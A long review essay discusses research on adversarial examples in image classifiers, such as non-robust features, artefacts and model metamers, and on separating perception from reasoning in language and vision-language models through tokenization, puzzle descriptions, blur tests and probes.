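The online journal *Distill* published other researchers' comments on the paper. In one of these, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, and that its choice of wrong labels passed on some of what it had learned. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it was right about 63 percent of the time. He labelled the 50,000 training photographs with its answers and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong, leaving the images unaltered. A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs still classified 49.7 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly.

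In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels read 91 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues was a special case of distillation, in which one network is trained on another's answers, and that the perturbations were not needed for learning.

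Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that distillation did take place but that it supports their view. Their result also held when the second network had a different design, so that network could only have picked up features, not copied the first one's weights. If the perturbations had consisted of features that are useless for ordinary photographs, the second network would have learned those features and done badly. They think Wallace's networks learned in a similar way. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network could learn that association from the mistake.

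The reply is convincing about the perturbations, but Wallace's experiments weaken one argument. They show that success after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of features that people cannot see, because the model may have learned from something visible, such as a green background. The evidence for hidden features has to come from the fixed labels, which make visible features misleading.

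Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much visible clues could have helped. Goh trained a simple classifier, limited to ten robust features, on each mislabelled CIFAR-10 collection. After training on the random labels, it correctly classified 23.5 percent of ordinary photographs, so the perturbations had added some robust clues to the new category. After training on the fixed labels, it correctly classified 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. The first figure is a lower limit, since a more complex classifier might find more clues.

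### Perturbations that are only bugs

Some adversarial perturbations appear to be noise. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that would fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same photographs. This restriction should exclude any pattern that networks generally learn from the data. The perturbations fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but a new network only 0.8 percent of the time. Perturbations from the standard method fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time.

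Nakkiran then repeated the experiment, giving each class a fixed wrong label, such as "deer" for cats. A network trained on the new perturbations classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. It gave the wrong label assigned to the class 75.9 percent of the time, so it had learned from the visible objects and ignored the perturbations. These labels also matched the first network's answers, so the result contradicts the suggestion that any labels taken from a trained network will pass on its knowledge.

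With standard perturbations, the results depended on how Nakkiran limited the size of the perturbation. When the limit applied to the change in each colour value, the second network gave the correct label for 23.7 percent of ordinary photographs and the shifted label for 40.4 percent. When the limit applied to the total change, it gave the correct label for 33.2 percent and the shifted label for 27.3 percent. Hidden patterns had an effect in both cases, but they had a stronger effect than the visible ones only in the first.

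Nakkiran also trained a network that was vulnerable to adversarial perturbations on a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. The network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10 percent of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule would have classified the images correctly even under very large perturbations. But the network memorised the wrong labels, and afterwards a change of about 1 percent of the distance from grey to white reversed almost all of its answers. A network whose training was stopped before it memorised the wrong labels was robust.

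Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They argue that fixing the bugs would leave the real but fragile patterns in place.

### What removing the fragile patterns costs

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. They used a network with adversarial training, which should have learned to ignore such features. For each photograph x, they started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and gradually changed it into an image x_r that produced nearly the same activity in the network's last layer before the answer:

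minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

where g(x) is the activity in that layer. They gave x_r the label of x. The rebuilt image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while any other features come from the unrelated starting photograph and are no guide to the label. As a control, they rebuilt the photographs in the same way with an ordinary network. They then gave new networks ordinary training on each set.

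| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) | Under perturbations of size 0.25 (%) | Under perturbations of size 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original photographs | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the original photographs | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

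A network trained on images rebuilt with the robust network, without any attacks during training, was itself fairly robust. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the content of the training images, and ordinary training does not inevitably produce it.

The effect on ordinary accuracy is less clear. Networks trained on these images were about 10 points less accurate than those trained on the originals, and Buckner takes this loss as evidence that the removed features were useful. But networks trained on the control images, which were meant to keep the non-robust features, were also almost 8 points less accurate. Most of the loss therefore probably came from rebuilding the images, and only about 2 points might be due to the missing features. Adversarial training on the original photographs involved no rebuilding and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so it is better evidence that non-robust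 features help networks classify ordinary photographs.

### Patterns created by the instrument

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Buckner argues that researchers had overlooked artefacts, a possibility between noise and real patterns. An artefact arises from an interaction between an instrument and the world. It can be systematic and useful for prediction, but someone who doesn't know its origin may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

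One of his examples is the Doppler effect. As a train passes, the pitch of its horn seems to drop, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed. Someone who understands the effect can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same principle to track storms.

Another example, the Gibbs phenomenon, is closer to what a network does. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and 1, the sum is

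(4/π) · [sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …]

Next to each jump, the sum overshoots the true value. Adding more waves brings the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height settles at about 9 percent of the jump's size. The overshoot is a reliable sign that a jump is near, but it misrepresents the signal's value there. Buckner suggests that it could help a doctor pick out the phases of a heartbeat, but could cause serious mistakes if used to measure the heart's voltage when setting a pacemaker.

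The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues cannot show whether non-robust features are artefacts of this kind. They show that the features predict the correct labels of new photographs, but a useful artefact would do so too. The best precedent is the faint checkerboard patterns that early image-generating networks left in their pictures. Researchers traced these patterns to a particular step in how the networks enlarge an image, and found ways to reduce them.

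Buckner proposes looking for non-robust features across many kinds of network and training, since a feature that turns up every time is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Perturbations also transfer between network designs, but this is limited evidence because those networks had similar training on the same photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which a feature counts as truly useful only if it remains useful under different methods of training. The paper concludes that non-robust features are less real than Ilyas and colleagues had claimed.

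Buckner acknowledges a weakness in this distinction. If an artefact is any pattern that processing introduces, it may be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. If artefacts are errors by definition, then whether a pattern is an artefact depends on what the user wants. Some animals with four kinds of colour receptor can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people cannot. Those contrasts depend on the animals' eyes, but it would be odd to call them artefacts.

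### Green, grue and the choice of features

Buckner connects the choice between visible and hidden features to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Let "grue" mean green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds will be blue after t. Scientists trust the first statement, and Goodman asked what justifies this.

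Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a time depends on which words you start with, so the mention of a time doesn't show that the word is artificial. Suppose "bleen" means blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and then the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is established in their habits of classification, which might be a historical accident.

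The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust the features that seem natural. By this standard, non-robust features are unnatural, because people do not notice them. But Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon the everyday sense of similarity wherever other features predicted better. Buckner infers that Quine would probably have accepted features that only networks can detect, if those features made science more successful.

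The grue puzzle closely matches the technical problem. Nakkiran notes that, under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so we cannot tell from accuracy on ordinary photographs which of the two a network has learned. They differ only when an image is perturbed, just as "green" and "grue" differ only after t. Goh constructed one such counterpart by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Buckner compares this mixture to grue and would discard it, since the robust part alone predicts at least as well. The experiment with fixed wrong labels suggests that networks use more than such mixtures. If they used only mixtures, the perturbations would have reversed only the useless part, and a network trained on the perturbed images would have failed on ordinary photographs.

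### Whether the network's answer could be correct

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner makes the bolder claim that some of the answers networks give to adversarial images may be correct. Buckner argues that networks correctly detect a resemblance in meaningless fooling images, and that in perturbed photographs they respond to features that predict the label in natural images. On this view, people may ignore those features only because their perception is less acute. Networks' success at predicting how proteins fold may depend on similarly complex patterns, and Buckner thinks that rejecting such patterns in science because people can't grasp them would be mere prejudice.

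This is a good argument for using hidden patterns in unaltered photographs or proteins, but a much weaker one for using them in a perturbed photograph of a cat. The task is to name the animal in the picture, and "deer" is wrong even if the pattern reliably accompanies deer elsewhere, because here a program added the pattern. At most, the network made a reasonable inference from misleading evidence, and the cat's shape was better evidence that was also available to it.

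A network is no less brittle because the patterns it relies on are real. Under perturbations of size 0.5 computed from each network's own weights, a network with ordinary training lost all its accuracy, while one of the same design with adversarial training was still 70.9 percent accurate. The perturbed photographs must therefore have held enough information for the task in most cases, and the ordinary network failed to use it. A pattern that is almost always linked to the right answer can still be a poor basis for classification if an adversary can learn of it and change it.

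The harm from relying on fragile patterns depends on how often someone exploits them. If a share q of the photographs carry adversarial perturbations, the ordinary network's accuracy is 95.25(1 − q) percent, and the robust network's is 90.83(1 − q) + 70.90q percent. The robust network is better once q exceeds about 6 percent. If nobody has a motive to interfere, the fragile patterns may be worth using, as long as a new camera or a change in image compression does not disturb them too.

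*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the answers networks give to perturbed images. It reports that covering part of an image changes a network's answer more easily when the image is perturbed than when it is clean. The paper attributes this to perturbed images lying close to the boundary between two answers.

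### Why the vulnerability persists

Some researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the number of values in an image. A perturbation can change thousands of values slightly, and in a space with that many dimensions, almost every point can be close to a boundary. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence for this effect and extends the geometric argument to attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the broad claim in its title for one family of networks. But Ilyas and colleagues had pointed out that adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks for the same images, so the number of values cannot be the whole explanation.

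Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at how many images a network accepts as examples of a category. For each category, they consider the set of all possible images that the network labels with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they start with random noise and adjust it until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary:

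d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here λ_j is the variance of the samples in direction j. If the samples vary in only one direction, d is 1, and if they vary equally in all directions, d is the number of values in the image.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. For CLIP, it was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, and a line of gibberish gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Most of the samples look like noise to people. If a network's "deer" set fills nearly the whole space of images, any photograph of a cat is close to some image in that set, and a small perturbation is enough to move it into the set.

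This explanation predicts that robust networks accept fewer kinds of image. Among 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack did have lower values of d, although d was still about 250 for the most robust. A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the figure of 10 describes only real photographs, and people would accept other images too. They still recognise a cat when every pixel has faint noise added, so the set of images that they recognise as a cat also, strictly speaking, extends in every direction. The method may also account for part of the high d, because the samples begin as random noise, which varies almost equally in all directions. If a small adjustment is enough to make the network give them the intended label, they will still vary that way at the end, and d may partly measure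 the same vulnerability that it is supposed to explain.

Networks have become more resistant to adversarial perturbations but can still be fooled. One of the most robust networks in the study correctly classified 71 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. That figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed more often. The study covers image classifiers and CLIP, not general-purpose models that answer in text.

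### Images that a network treats as equivalent

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same colour if they excite the receptors in the eye equally. Metamers provide another way to compare the features that people and networks use, without changing a network's answer.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for networks. They recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity there. These networks only pass signals forward, so all later stages also matched, as did the network's answer. The researchers kept an image only if the match was far closer than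 for two unrelated images and the network gave it the same label as the original.

People then viewed each image briefly and chose from the usual 16 categories. If people ignore the same differences between images as the network does, they should recognise the metamers too. The first experiment tested 22 people on metamers from five standard networks, and the second tested 21 people on metamers from five networks with larger training sets. People usually recognised metamers matched at an early stage, but they did worse at later stages and were close to chance at the last ones. The networks recognised these metamers as well as natural images.

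The result was similar for hearing. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and chose the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Metamers from late stages of two speech networks sounded like noise, and people recognised few of them.

Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause. Networks trained without labels produced late-stage metamers that were just as hard to recognise. So did networks trained on photographs in the style of paintings, so a bias towards texture over shape is not the explanation. Adversarial training made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still never recognised late-stage metamers as well as natural images.

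An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer while people still see the same object, so the network is sensitive to something that people ignore. Metamers reveal the opposite difference. The network's answer stays the same when people no longer see the object, so the network is insensitive to something that people need. Fixing one problem need not fix the other, since among 25 networks with adversarial training, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

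Metamers are good evidence that people and networks use different features, but not that networks are brittle, since the network has lost no accuracy. Researchers can also test people on a network's metamers but not the reverse, because nobody can compute metamers for the late stages of human vision. Those images might be just as hard for a network to recognize.

Many of the differences that a network ignores seem to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that people were more likely to recognise a network's metamers if other networks recognised them too. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, used this idea to make better metamers by matching an image to several networks in turn. Even late-stage metamers were recognisable and fairly natural when made with four convolutional networks, but not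 when made with four ordinary vision transformers. They assessed the images using other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

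## Separating perception from reasoning in language and vision-language models

An image classifier only has to name what is in a picture, but a model that answers questions in text usually has to reason about its input as well. A wrong answer may therefore come from misreading the input or from reasoning badly about it. To tell which, researchers change the form of the input while keeping the question the same, or look for the right answer in the model's internal activity.

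### Letters and tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number. The model therefore does not receive the text letter by letter. A common word is often a single token, while "strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry".

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). This method splits a large body of text into single bytes (one per letter in plain English), then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. The resulting vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that different developers' tokenizers often split the same word in different places.

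A person asked "How many r's are in strawberry?" can look at the letters and count them, but the model receives only a few numbers. This is therefore an input difference, in the terms used earlier. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's, so the model can use that fact only if it has learned the token's spelling from its training text.

For some time even the largest models answered that "strawberry" has two r's. *From Tokens To Agents* already describes this as a past failure. But success on one famous word is weak evidence of a general ability to count letters, because many people have since published the answer.

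### How much of the failure tokens explain

The most direct test changes only the tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 1,001 letter-counting questions in the usual tokens and then with one token per letter. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent, removing about a fifth of the errors. This may understate the effect of the tokens, because the model had never trained on text split into single letters. On 20 general benchmarks, it kept only 79 percent of its usual performance with text in that form.

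Changing the tokens made a bigger difference in arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, varying both how the strings were tokenized and how the model answered. In one version the letters ran together, so the tokenizer merged them into groups. In another, quotation marks and commas made each letter a separate token. The model either answered at once or first wrote out a running count.

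| Letters in the string | Merged letters, immediate answer (%) | Separate letters, immediate answer (%) | Merged letters, running count (%) | Separate letters, running count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |

For the shortest strings, separating the letters removed 94 percent of the errors when the model kept a running count, but only 29 percent when it answered immediately. Tokens were therefore not the only obstacle. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can update a count before it answers. Writing the count down lets it continue from the last number it wrote. With the longer strings, neither separating the letters nor keeping a running count helped much without the other.

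In studies of ordinary words, however, letter-counting errors seem to have little to do with tokens. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words and other strings of four to ten characters and let them reply only with a number. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.5 percent of the time, and the average model 77.3 percent. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with correct answers (−0.05 on average). Word length had a stronger correlation (−0.21), and the true count had the strongest (−0.31). *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) likewise reports that errors in eight models depended mainly on how many letters a word repeats and had no connection with how common its tokens were.

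*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports differences in word puzzles of only 1 to 5 points between one-token and two-token words of the same length, compared with 25 points between four-letter and seven-letter words. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens.

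These results do not contradict the experiments that changed the tokens. Letters are almost as hidden in a two-token word as in a one-token word, so comparing the two cannot show how the model would do if it received the letters. The correlations rule out the simpler idea that letters are harder to count in words split into more tokens.

Tokens have a clearer effect on questions about position, such as where the first "e" in "cheese" is. GPT-4o answered only 64.7 percent of these correctly. The length of the token containing the letter was more strongly linked to GPT-4o's errors than any other property Uzan and Pinter measured.

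Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, argue that nothing inherent prevents language models from counting letters, and they stress the value of reasoning before answering. The experiment with running counts supports both claims. These tests mostly used GPT-4o and smaller or older models, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Spelling that the model has learned but does not use

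Many models have learned how their tokens are spelled. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B correctly spelled out 94.4 percent of its tokens, though Amber-6.7B, a model of similar size, spelled out only 58.9 percent. If a model can spell a word but not count its letters, the counting error must come from something other than the input.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word, and looked for the count inside the models. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and some answered "1" nearly every time.

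The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the correct count with more than 80 percent accuracy from most layers, even for words they had not been trained on. They did so whether or not the model's own answer was right. The researchers also converted the activity at each layer into a provisional answer, and found that the last layers tended to push the models from the right count towards a stock answer such as "1". Larger models and models trained to follow instructions behaved in much the same way.

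The experiment shows that tokenisation had not hidden the letters from the models, so some of the failure must come from how they use what they have learned about spelling. Datta and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it. Each probe learned to count one particular letter from up to a thousand examples of each count, whereas the model has to work out from the question which letter to count. If a layer held only the word's spelling, a probe might do the counting itself.

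Developers can also make spelling easier for models to learn. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a way to help a model spell its tokens by changing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Small models trained this way improved on both spelling and standard benchmarks, and they could count the r's in "strawberry".

### Describing a puzzle before solving it

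Visual puzzles raise the same question about perception and reasoning. In 2019, François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test how well people and machines solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow cell in the corner determines how far to rotate a green shape. People find such puzzles easy, and many researchers have taken models' low scores as a sign of weak reasoning.

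Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the main problem was perception. They pointed out that people also struggle with these puzzles when they see the grids as lists of numbers instead of coloured pictures.

To test the idea, they compared two ways of using a vision-language model. In the standard one, the model received all the images in a puzzle and answered directly. In the other, it first described each image without seeing the rest, then solved the puzzle using the descriptions. It could not infer the rule while describing an image, because finding the rule requires comparing images. In the paper's formal definition, the model still has the images when it solves the puzzle.

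The researchers used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver must find what one group of drawings has in common and another group lacks. In ACRE, the solver must work out which objects make a board light up.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only (%) | With descriptions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 | 12.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 | 11.0 |
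| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 | 12.5 |

The gains were much larger when a stronger model wrote the descriptions. With descriptions from GPT-4o, the weaker LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5 percent of the ACRE puzzles, compared with the 93 percent that GPT-4o solved on its own. The better descriptions closed about 85 percent of the gap between the two models.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for a sample of puzzles and classified each failure by its first mistake. They report that about 80 percent of failures began with a perceptual error, such as misidentifying an object. The counts below combine mistakes about the example images and the test image.

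| Puzzles inspected | Perception errors, images only | Reasoning errors, images only | Perception errors, with descriptions | Reasoning errors, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from Mini-ARC | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| 100 from Bongard-LOGO | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 50 from ACRE | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| Total | 103 | 17 | 62 | 34 |

The descriptions reduced perception errors by 41, but reasoning errors rose by 17, so the models solved only 24 more puzzles. Counting only the first mistake can hide cases where a model misread the grid but would have missed the rule anyway. The 80 percent figure is therefore not the share of failures that perfect perception would fix. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles.

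### Whether describing is already reasoning

A description leaves out most of what could be said about a grid. The same grid could be described cell by cell, or as "a green cross in the upper left". If the hidden rule rotates the cross, choosing to mention the cross already solves part of the puzzle. Wang and colleagues made part of this choice for the model by writing instructions for each set of puzzles that directed it to features people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes.

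In their defence, the model described each image alone, so the choice could not depend on the puzzle's rule. People also seem to group cells into objects effortlessly, before they start to think about a rule. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as perception. If grouping cells into objects counts, the experiment shows a bottleneck in perception; if it is reasoning instead, the models were failing at an early part of the reasoning. Either way, much of the difficulty arose before the model had to compare the images.

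Describing the images first also gives the model more text to work with and lets it handle one image at a time, and either might help by itself. A useful control would be to list the colour of every cell without grouping the cells into objects. If the list helped as much as the descriptions, the model had probably been misreading the colours. If only the descriptions helped, the improvement more likely came from the choice of objects.

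GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, so a score of 8 percent on Mini-ARC does not measure how far current models trail people. Wang and colleagues also leave out programs built specially for ARC, though they mention one approach that made large gains by treating the puzzles as a vision problem, using a network that turns one image directly into another.

### Answers that survive blur

A vision-language model can sometimes answer a question about an image without using the image. To find out how often this happens, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images in twelve benchmarks at seven increasing levels. They tested three small open models: the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-VL and a 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA. They report that outlines were completely indistinguishable at the strongest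 level of blur.

An answer counted as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. This rule excludes cases where a model changes its answer and later returns to the original by luck. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed independently each time would match its original answer at all seven levels once in 128 tries on average.

| Model | Answers unchanged throughout (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Accuracy at strongest blur (%) | Accuracy with no image (%) |
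|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 32.2 | −22.8 | 37.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 28.7 | −28.4 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA 7B | 48.1 | −12.4 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

The first two columns of figures weight each benchmark equally, and the last two weight each question equally. At the strongest blur, the models were about as accurate as with no image, so on average they got almost nothing useful from the picture. Yet they kept 29 to 48 percent of their original answers throughout.

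Stability of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust, because a model that ignores the picture also gives stable answers. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen 7B had to say what some cows were eating. The correct answer was grain, but the model answered "hay" at every level of blur. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was visible to the general fact that cows eat hay. LLaVA had the smallest fall in accuracy of the three models, but this could mean only that it relied less on the images to begin with.

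The answers that stayed the same after blurring were about as accurate as the full set of answers on clear images, with differences of +0.3, +3.1 and +0.9 points. An unchanged answer is either right both before and after the blur or wrong both times, so blur cannot alter the accuracy of a fixed group of them. The figures therefore show that these answers were already about as accurate as average before the blur, and the correct ones received full credit on the benchmarks.

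An unchanged answer also does not prove that the model ignored the clear image. Suppose a model has to say whether an object is present in each of 100 pictures, and it is present in 50. On clear pictures, the model correctly answers "yes" to 46 of those 50 and "no" to 47 of the others. Under heavy blur it can't find anything, so it always answers "no". Then 51 answers are unchanged and 47 of them, or 92 percent, are right, even though the model used the clear pictures. Its overall accuracy falls from 93 to 50 percent. The results for RePOPE, a benchmark with questions of this type, look similar. About half of the answers were unchanged, 93.3 percent of those were right, and overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent.

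Resizing may also remove blur before a picture reaches the model. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found that blur and noise applied to full-size pictures hardly affected three models with small, fixed input sizes, because shrinking the pictures to fit had removed most of the distortion. The same distortions had a clear effect when applied after shrinking. A blur of fixed width also does less damage to a larger picture, so some of the stability that Zhou and colleagues found may be due to detail that survived the blur.

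### When the image contradicts what the model expects

Editing an image so that the right answer changes is a stronger test than blurring it. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one with a third leg, and asked the models to count. Qwen 3B was right about 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit.

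Probes could often read the true number from the models' middle layers. In about half of the cases where Qwen 3B gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer put more than 50 percent probability on the true one. For Qwen 7B, the share was 62.5 percent.

To find out which layers affected the answer, the researchers ran Qwen 3B on the normal picture and replaced its internal state at the end of the question with the state from a run on the edited picture. Replacing the state at early layers made almost no difference. The effect jumped at layer 27 of 36 and reached 0.30 at the last layer, measured in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. An increase of 0.30 multiplies the odds of the true number over the familiar one by only about 1.35, which was far too little to change the answer for most pictures.

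Further training raised Qwen 3B's accuracy on a set of edited pictures from 11.6 to 65.2 percent. This suggests the original model failed to use information it had received. But the training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

Vankadaru and DuTell studied similar conflicts in eleven open models. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. With clear pictures, the models favoured what the image showed in 64 to 82 percent of cases. They measured how the clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation affected the choice:

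ln(P / (1 − P)) = a · ln τ − b · π + c

Here P is the probability that the model follows the image, τ is the clarity of the image, and π is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image. The numbers a, b and c are fitted to each model's answers. In ten of the eleven models, clearer images and weaker expectations both reliably made the model more likely to follow the image. But together they explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation between cases, so the formula describes a tendency and predicts individual answers poorly.

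The models' answers depended most on the unexpected object. Blurring the eagle had more effect than blurring the rest of the picture. When the whole picture was blurry, restoring only the object raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points. The models were therefore using the relevant evidence, even if expectation sometimes outweighed it.

A shorter test suggests that current commercial models depend on the object too. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed the image 83 to 91 percent of the time when they received only the part containing the object, and 30 to 51 percent of the time when they received a random part of the same size.

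A model that follows its expectations or a caption may be right to do so if it can barely make out the image. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, try to separate weak evidence from bad weighting by comparing models with an ideal observer. They gave four small open models an image together with a document that contradicted it. For each case they measured how far the image alone and the document alone shifted the model between the two answers. If L is the logarithm of the odds of the document's answer over the image's answer, then

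L(both) − L(neither) = w_I [L(image) − L(neither)] + w_T [L(text) − L(neither)]

An ideal observer with two independent sources of evidence would have both weights equal to 1. If the image alone barely changes the model's output, the model extracts little information from the image. If the image alone changes the output strongly but w_I is low, the model extracts the information but underweights it.

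The two LLaVA models gave text 23 and 32 percent more weight than images, relative to the evidence they got from each. InternVL3 gave text 32 percent less weight, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced. So when two models follow a false document, one may have extracted little evidence from the image while the other gave that evidence too little weight. One assumption behind the standard is that the model's response to the document alone correctly measures the document's strength, but a sensible reader might trust a document less after seeing a clear picture that contradicts it.

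### Losing information between stages

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined where vision-language models lose visual information. These models usually have three parts: an encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a projection that converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself, called the decoder, which produces the answer. The researchers trained probes on the output of each part and compared the probes' results with the model's answers in words.

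The best models did well throughout on coarse categories such as dog or car. The table shows the results for breeds of dog and species of bird, where guessing would be right 6.6 percent of the time.

| Model | Probe on encoder (%) | Probe on projection (%) | Probe on decoder (%) | Answer in words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 39.3 | 16.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 92.9 | 93.3 | 44.6 | 12.5 |
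| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 30.0 | 24.5 |

The first and last columns are not quite comparable, because the probes were trained on labelled dogs and birds for this task and the models were not. But the probes on the decoder had the same training and were also inaccurate. The breed was easy to read from the encoder and the projection, but much harder to read from the decoder. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training in connecting such details with words. Only 0.17 percent of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds. A larger decoder raised LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy on dogs from 31.0 to 49.4 percent, still far below that of the probe on its encoder.

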